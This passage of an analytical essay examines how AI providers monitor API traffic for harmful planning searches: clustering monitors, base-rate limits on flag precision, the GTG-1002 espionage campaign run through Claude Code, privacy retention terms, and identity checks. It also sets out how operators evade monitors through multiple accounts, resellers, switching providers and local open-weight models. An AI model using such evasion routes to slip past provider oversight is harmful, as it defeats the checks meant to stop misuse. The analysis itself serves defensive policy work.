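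Clustering lets a monitor compare requests across all customers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with the earlier requests closest in meaning. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has built up enough moderate suspicion, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse. Fewer than about 1% of requests were noticeably delayed. The researchers tested the monitor on computer-security tasks hidden in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic.

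| Study | Harmful activity | Detector | Caught | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | Split-up biology and security questions | Memory of each user's most suspicious queries | AUC of 0.86 | Included in AUC |
| Pramod and colleagues | Split-up agent tasks | Reads the whole conversation | 95.6% | Up to 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | Phishing and weapon making over several sessions | Inventory per user | 75.0% | About 3.6% (calculated) |
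| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Security tasks, with 10 times as much harmless traffic | Groups similar requests | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Same, with 100 times as much harmless traffic | Groups similar requests | 65.8% | 1.47% |

In the last row, a monitor without the grouping caught 55% at the same false-positive rate, so the grouping still helped. But harmful requests got harder to find as the harmless traffic grew, and real providers have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

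All these detectors start from some sign of harm, either a suspicion score for each query or an expert's list of dangerous components. The officer's queries would be easy to group because they share a background and an outcome, but nothing in the group would look suspicious. That is the right result for a relief agency, but the detectors would also find nothing suspicious in the queries of a trader planning to corner the local market in filters. The trader might ask how likely the price is to double by day twelve, and an agency drawing up a budget could ask the same question.

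A hosted predictor has one advantage over a chat assistant for detection, because an action-conditional query has to include the outcome. If the outcome is plainly harmful, the guardrail can block the first query and the provider doesn't need a log. A record of past queries matters most when the outcome sounds innocent and the harm depends on who wants it or why.

Refusals can make a harmless planning search look suspicious. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for users who send close variants of a request the system has already refused, since this often means they are trying to get around the refusal. A planning loop produces the same pattern by accident. If the guardrail refused to assess one road because it passes an army base, the officer's program would still send its questions about the other seven, each differing from the refused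 one by a few words.

### How Anthropic noticed GTG-1002

In 2025, a provider eventually noticed a harmful project whose individual requests looked legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that it believes, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the important decisions.

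At the peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected the figure the next day. The corrected rate is much less distinctive. If the officer's program asked about 90 plans in three wordings each, it would send 270 queries per decision. At the Start tier's limit of about 100 queries a minute, that would take under three minutes and average nearly two queries a second. A rate like this is good evidence that a program is sending the requests, but most paying API customers are running programs.

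Anthropic also noticed that the requests contained a lot of data and the replies little text, which suggested that the AI was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. This pattern would not distinguish a planning search from ordinary use of a hosted predictor, since every customer sends a long description and gets back one number.

According to the report, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The report doesn't specify which system detected it or how much activity that took. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. The officer's whole operation lasts twelve days and consists of six short bursts, so there is much less sustained activity to notice and little time to investigate.

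GTG-1002 was also easier to recognise than a planning search would be. Claude itself scanned networks, tested passwords and sorted stolen files, so Anthropic's records showed the intrusion itself as well as the questions about it. An operator who uses a hosted predictor takes the actions elsewhere, so the provider's log would show only the queries.

### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to find is rare. Let π be the share of accounts that belong to malicious planners, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

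πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, 100 of which belong to malicious planners, and its detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It flags 90 planners and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to planners. Anthropic says its classifier for extraction attempts has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, so that rate is not an unreasonable target. The published detectors for split-up misuse are much less selective. The table applies their rates to the same million accounts.

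| Rates used | Malicious planners flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration: 90% caught, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Grouped requests, heavy traffic: 65.8%, 1.47% | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| Grouped requests, light traffic: 87.2%, 3.09% | 87 | 30,900 | 0.3% |
| Inventory per user: 75.0%, 3.6% | 75 | 35,700 | 0.2% |
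| Whole-conversation monitor: 95.6%, 10% | 96 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

These rows give only a rough idea of scale. The studies measured their rates on conversations or test scenarios, and a detector has fifty chances to make a mistake about a customer who has fifty conversations. The calculated 3.6% also comes from only six false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 7.5%. None of the studies tested planning searches.

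A provider would therefore need a second review before acting against anyone. The starting odds are about 1 malicious planner to 10,000 innocent accounts. The illustrative detector multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.001 = 900, which leaves 9 planners for every 100 innocent accounts among those it flags. If the provider wants nine out of ten accounts it acts against to be planners, the odds have to reach 9 to 1, so the review must multiply them by another 100. It could do this by confirming 90% of the flagged planners and wrongly confirming 0.9% of the flagged innocent accounts. For every million innocent accounts, the provider would then act against 81 planners and 9 innocent customers.

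Reviewing the flagged accounts is hard because the 1,000 innocent ones are the customers who look most like malicious planners, such as insurers, freight companies and the biochemist. A reviewer who reads the same log will tend to make the same mistakes, so the review needs new information, such as what the customer's organisation does or an explanation from the customer. At half an hour each, the 1,090 cases would take one reviewer about 14 weeks, but the agency's filters have to arrive within twelve days.

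The calculation so far assumes that the detector flags malicious planners and usually ignores harmless ones. A detector built on the features in the two invented logs would respond to any planning, malicious or harmless. If 10,000 of the million accounts ran harmless planning loops and the detector flagged 90% of those too, it would flag 9,000 harmless planners, 90 malicious ones and about 990 other customers. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. Making the detector better at recognising planning would not help, since it would also catch more harmless planners.

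Repeated checks increase the number of innocent accounts flagged. If the provider screened every account monthly and the errors were independent, a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 11,900 innocent accounts at least once in a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each would have far more trouble.

How much these errors matter depends on what the provider does with a flag. At 8% precision, closing every flagged account would shut out eleven innocent customers for each malicious planner. Asking flagged customers what their queries are for would burden them much less, though a trader could give as convincing an answer as an aid agency.

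### What privacy terms hide from the provider

All of this works only if the provider keeps its customers' queries long enough to compare them. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which would cover the officer's whole operation. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, under zero data retention, the company doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

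For the officer's search, that would leave 90 unconnected questions about water filters. The provider could no longer see that the questions share an outcome, that later rounds keep the best plans from earlier ones, or that the description of the flood changes as the agency acts. A provider that bills by the token must still count tokens, so it would know roughly how much the customer used and when, but those are the least useful features for distinguishing the officer from a scientist.

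OpenAI and Anthropic both consider this loss serious for their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system that connected the two conversations might recognise preparations for an attack.

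Anthropic first responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions without giving its staff access to the content. When the system detects something, OpenAI receives a signal that names only the type of activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI then decides whether to act, and customers investigate with their own records, which they can share in an appeal. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to begin introducing the system and publish a technical paper in September.

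Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction and now lets some organisations use its Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a longer-term arrangement in which automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse or stolen credentials. The logs can stay in storage that the customer controls, and the flags go straight to the customer without Anthropic's employees needing to review them.

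A flag's usefulness depends on who receives it. If an employee misused the relief agency's account to plan a theft of the filters, a flag sent to the agency would reach the people best placed to stop it. But if the agency itself were the malicious planner, the flag would only alert the agency. OpenAI's design keeps the decision to act with the provider, but a signal that names a type of activity works best when that activity is suspicious in itself. OpenAI could act on a flag for "possible preparation for a cyberattack", but a flag for "comparing ways to deliver goods" would apply to much of the world's freight industry.

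Aggregate analysis can restore some of a provider's view of how its model is used without exposing individual customers. Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, summarises each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries and describes each group. A language model then checks the descriptions for private information and grades them from 1 to 5. Clio also drops groups with few users or few conversations (for example, fewer than 50), according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could still leak from such a system.

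The officer's first eight questions would fall below that conversation threshold. All 90 might pass it if each were a separate conversation, but Clio would probably still drop them because they come from one user. Clio is therefore the wrong tool for finding a particular planner. It also needs conversations to analyze, and zero retention may leave none.

It could, however, estimate how many customers use a predictor to compare possible actions, and for what. A provider needs that number for the base-rate calculation, where the guess of 10,000 harmless planners lowered the share of correct flags from 8% to less than 1%. It would also help a provider notice a new kind of planning once many customers had taken it up, and write a narrower rule for the cases it worries about.

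Even summaries carry some risk. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive all the filters, especially if several stages fail in the same way, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. If several aid agencies were planning deliveries to the same flooded district, a thief or speculator might learn from a published summary of their questions which towns were about to run out of clean water.

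## What if the operator uses many accounts, several providers or another model?

A query log shows a planning search only if it records the whole search. The officer could spread the questions across several accounts or providers, or put them to a model running on the agency's own computers. A provider can do a fair amount about extra accounts on its own service, much less about questions sent to its competitors, and nothing about a model the operator runs locally.

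### Accounts, identity and payment

Suppose a provider caps each account at ten queries for the whole relief operation. If six colleagues at the agency each opened an account, they would have 60 queries between them, enough for the 59-plan shortlist. Separate allowances add up when people pool the answers, as the budgets of colluding analysts do in privacy theory. None of the six would have lied to the provider, and all would pass an identity check.

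Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, but they don't reveal what the answers are for. In April 2026 Anthropic became the first major chatbot company to ask some users for a government ID and, in some cases, a live selfie, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check and that signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, can trigger it, but eight questions about warehouses would show no such signs.

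OpenAI has a broader rule for organisations that use its API. Each must verify with a physical ID, and one ID can verify only one organisation in 90 days, according to the Chinese trade publication Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). With a cap of ten queries per organisation, an operator who wanted all 1,620 answers would need 162 people willing to lend an ID. That would stop most individuals and small firms. Huxiu expects the rule to end the trade in bulk accounts, but OpenAI later reported acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for extraction, which suggests the trade continued.

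The checks also exclude some honest people. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the process typically takes under five minutes but requires an original physical document, not a scan, digital ID or temporary paper ID. A member of the local relief group who lost a passport in the flood and holds a paper replacement would fail. But a check can also help customers whom the provider has flagged by mistake. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said in June that the ID requirement in its new privacy policy would apply to a small group of users with flagged but not banned accounts, to let them appeal.

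Payment checks have similar limits. Accounts that share a card are easy to connect, and shared payment methods helped expose one of the extraction campaigns. But according to Anthropic, resellers have also used stolen cards and stolen access keys. In those cases, the payment record identifies the victim instead of the reseller.

Linking accounts works better than checking them one at a time. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. The Alibaba case shows why this is necessary, since the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. But honest colleagues also share a network, a bank card and a way of phrasing questions. If a forecast provider merged every account on a university's network into one allowance, it would treat hundreds of unrelated researchers as a single planner.

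Resellers cause the opposite problem, because one account can carry requests from many people. Anthropic found an account that relayed tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A detector that keeps a history for each account would combine their projects, and could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real planning search among the rest. Some of the people sending these requests may not know where their requests go. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

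The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups requests by meaning, so it doesn't need to know who sent them. The officer's questions all begin with the same paragraph about the same flood, so a provider that keeps the text could link them even if they came from six accounts or through a reseller. It could then tell that someone was looking for the best way to deliver water filters, but it would know less about who that was than if the questions had all come from one account.

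### Searches spread over several providers

Using more than one predictor is ordinary good practice. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, the best-scoring plan on a shortlist of 59 had a 68% chance of success. If the predictors are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging in a second predictor's scores for all 59 plans would raise that chance to 69%, and adding a third would raise it to 70%. Averaging also protects against plans that one predictor badly overrates, since the others will usually give them ordinary scores. A provider therefore can't treat a customer's use of its competitors as a warning sign.

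When an operator splits one search between providers, instead of sending the same questions to each, no provider's log contains the whole search, and later questions in one log may build on answers in another. The operator loses some accuracy this way because two predictors rarely score plans on the same scale, so a plan that scores 0.84 with one may be worse than a plan that scores 0.80 with the other.

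An operator can also move to the least strict provider. Zhipu, the Chinese developer mentioned earlier, first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there weaker. A strict query budget at one provider would also push planners to other providers.

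OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about extraction through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they founded with Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries a Bloomberg report from April 2026. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and authorities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) calls for more such sharing and recommends correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which are services that offer many companies' models through one connection.

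The useful indicators are signs of known abuse, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, and a relief agency with one legitimate account at each of two providers would show none. To find that both accounts are part of one search, the providers would have to compare their customers' identities or queries. Anthropic tells users that their verification data stays with Anthropic and Persona, the company that runs the check, unless the law requires disclosure, so matching IDs with OpenAI would break that promise. Comparing queries would reveal customers' plans to a competitor.

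Sharing flags also spreads mistakes. Suppose a million customers each use the same three providers, and each provider wrongly flags 0.1% of them, independently of the others. If each provider acts only on its own flags, it shuts out 1,000 customers, who can still use the other two. If the providers act on each other's flags, about 3,000 customers lose access to all three.

### What the law allows

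American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and uncertainty about the law limits what AI companies will share with each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that exchanging narrow security information would probably be lawful under the usual test, in which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Company lawyers would still have to analyse each exchange, and cautious lawyers will slow the process. A Lawfare article similarly says that companies may avoid cooperating merely because they think regulators might object.

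Companies that share warnings about hackers used to face the same uncertainty. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't be a barrier to legitimate sharing of this kind, and in 2015 Congress passed a law protecting it. The Just Security article proposes the same two steps for AI. Its author works for an organisation that has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on AI.

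A Senate bill introduced on 23 July would do part of this (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). It would create an affirmative defence for AI developers who work together in good faith and only to address a "covered AI-security risk" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). A company could still be sued, but it could win by proving that it met these conditions. Schnabel and Crane (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026) support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

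A joint limit on planning would be much harder to defend than shared warnings. If the providers agreed that no customer could buy more than 50 answers per goal across all of them, competitors would be agreeing to sell less, which is close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. The bill would help them only if planning counted as a covered risk, and a search for the best port probably wouldn't.

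Official action in 2026 has been about extraction. On 22 April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would require the government to identify and publicly list the entities responsible for extraction, set up a confidential channel for model owners to report attacks, and authorise sanctions. The next day the White House promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

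Two House members introduced another bill on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have NIST, the American standards institute, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting them. Congress seems not to have passed the April bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an opinion article in a student journal.

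The three security agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies would let providers do this without telling the operator. This advice would be dangerous for a provider of forecasts to follow. Secretly altering answers has the same drawback as the hidden safeguards that Anthropic withdrew, and a mistaken shared indicator could lead a provider to alter an honest customer's answers.

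### Letting a local model do most of the search

An operator can avoid most hosted queries by using an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. The local model scores many plans, and the operator sends only the best few to the hosted predictor. Programmers often combine cheap and expensive models this way to save money rather than to avoid limits.

The table extends the earlier example with bell-shaped errors. Suppose the local model's errors are typically twice as large as the hosted predictor's and independent of them. When both models score a plan, the officer gives more weight to the hosted predictor's score.

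| Search | Hosted queries | Cost at $0.40 each | Winner's true chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local model scores 59 plans | 0 | $0 | 65% |
| Hosted predictor scores 10 plans | 10 | $4 | 65% |
| Hosted predictor scores 59 plans | 59 | $24 | 68% |
| Local model scores 59, hosted predictor scores the best 10 | 10 | $4 | 68% |
| Local model scores all 262,144, hosted predictor scores the best 10 | 10 | $4 | 74% |
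| Hosted predictor scores all 262,144 | 262,144 | $104,858 | 76% |

With help from a much weaker local model, ten hosted answers are about as useful as 59 without it. A cap of ten queries therefore removes almost none of the shortlist's benefit, whereas it removed a third when the officer had only the hosted predictor. The log would contain ten questions about sensible ways to deliver water filters, which is too few for most of the detectors described earlier.

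The 74% is less reliable than the other figures because it depends on the errors following a bell curve. If the local model badly overrates one plan in a thousand, those plans would probably fill its top ten. The hosted predictor would then return ten low scores, and the officer would have to pay for more answers further down the list. Models that have learned from similar text may also make similar mistakes, which would make the hosted predictor less useful as a check on the local model. Scoring the complete list locally would also occupy one machine for three days at one second per answer.

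### Using an open-weight model alone

If an open-weight model is good enough, the operator doesn't need the hosted predictor. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Neither estimate measures scientific prediction. A benchmark question has an answer its author can check, and an attempt to break into a test system visibly succeeds or fails. A planner needs well-calibrated probabilities for the results of actions nobody has taken yet. Two models could have the same benchmark scores even if one gives a 90% chance of success to plans that succeed 60% of the time. A lag in months also doesn't show how much the success of plans would differ, which is what the officer cares about.

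The lag in forecasting could therefore be longer or shorter than four months. If one company trained something like the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, open-weight developers might need years to copy the method, or might never try. In other fields there is no lag; geneticists, for example, can already download AlphaGenome's weights for non-commercial work.

The lag may also depend on how well providers prevent extraction. Most models from Chinese laboratories are open-weight, and the American security agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or computer security even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Forecasting skill might carry over in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

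If extraction explains much of the progress of open-weight models, better defences should lengthen the lag. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Just Security points out that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory's work. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also notes that developers can buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with American models, which account bans do little to prevent.

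### The margin that remains

A provider's barriers can only take away the advantage its predictor has over the best substitute. In the example, the 59-plan shortlist adds eight percentage points, but the operator could get about five of them with the local model alone, so even a perfect barrier would remove only about three.

The margin also shrinks with time for any fixed goal. If the four-month lag held for forecasting, a plan that needs the best hosted predictor in November 2026 would need only an open-weight model by March 2027. That delay would rule out waiting for an agency that has twelve days to deliver its filters, but it would hardly matter to someone who could wait until spring. For operators who compete with each other, however, being four months behind could be a lasting disadvantage, however good open-weight models become. A trader, for example, gains from having a better forecast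 than other traders.

Even a margin of a few points could be worth protecting, because it could matter most for the hardest goals. Suppose that a plan works only if every decision in it is sound, and that the hosted predictor picks a sound option 90% of the time while the open-weight model does so 80% of the time. For a plan with six decisions, the chance of getting them all right is 53% with the hosted predictor and 26% with the open-weight model. For a plan with thirty decisions, the chances are 4.2% and 0.12%, so the operator with the hosted predictor is about 34 times as likely to succeed. A provider might therefore still delay the longest and most demanding plans, even though it can't affect easy goals, for which either model is good enough.

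This reply assumes that the better predictor keeps its advantage on hard goals, which isn't certain. Many hard goals depend on how other people react, and Ni and colleagues found that larger models were little better at predicting those reactions. The two figures might then be 62% and 60% per decision, and the advantage over thirty decisions would be less than threefold.

If a local model has already narrowed the search, the hosted model's advantage is also concentrated in a few answers. A volume cap does little against an operator who needs only ten decisive answers, so the provider would have to judge each question as it arrives or know who is asking.
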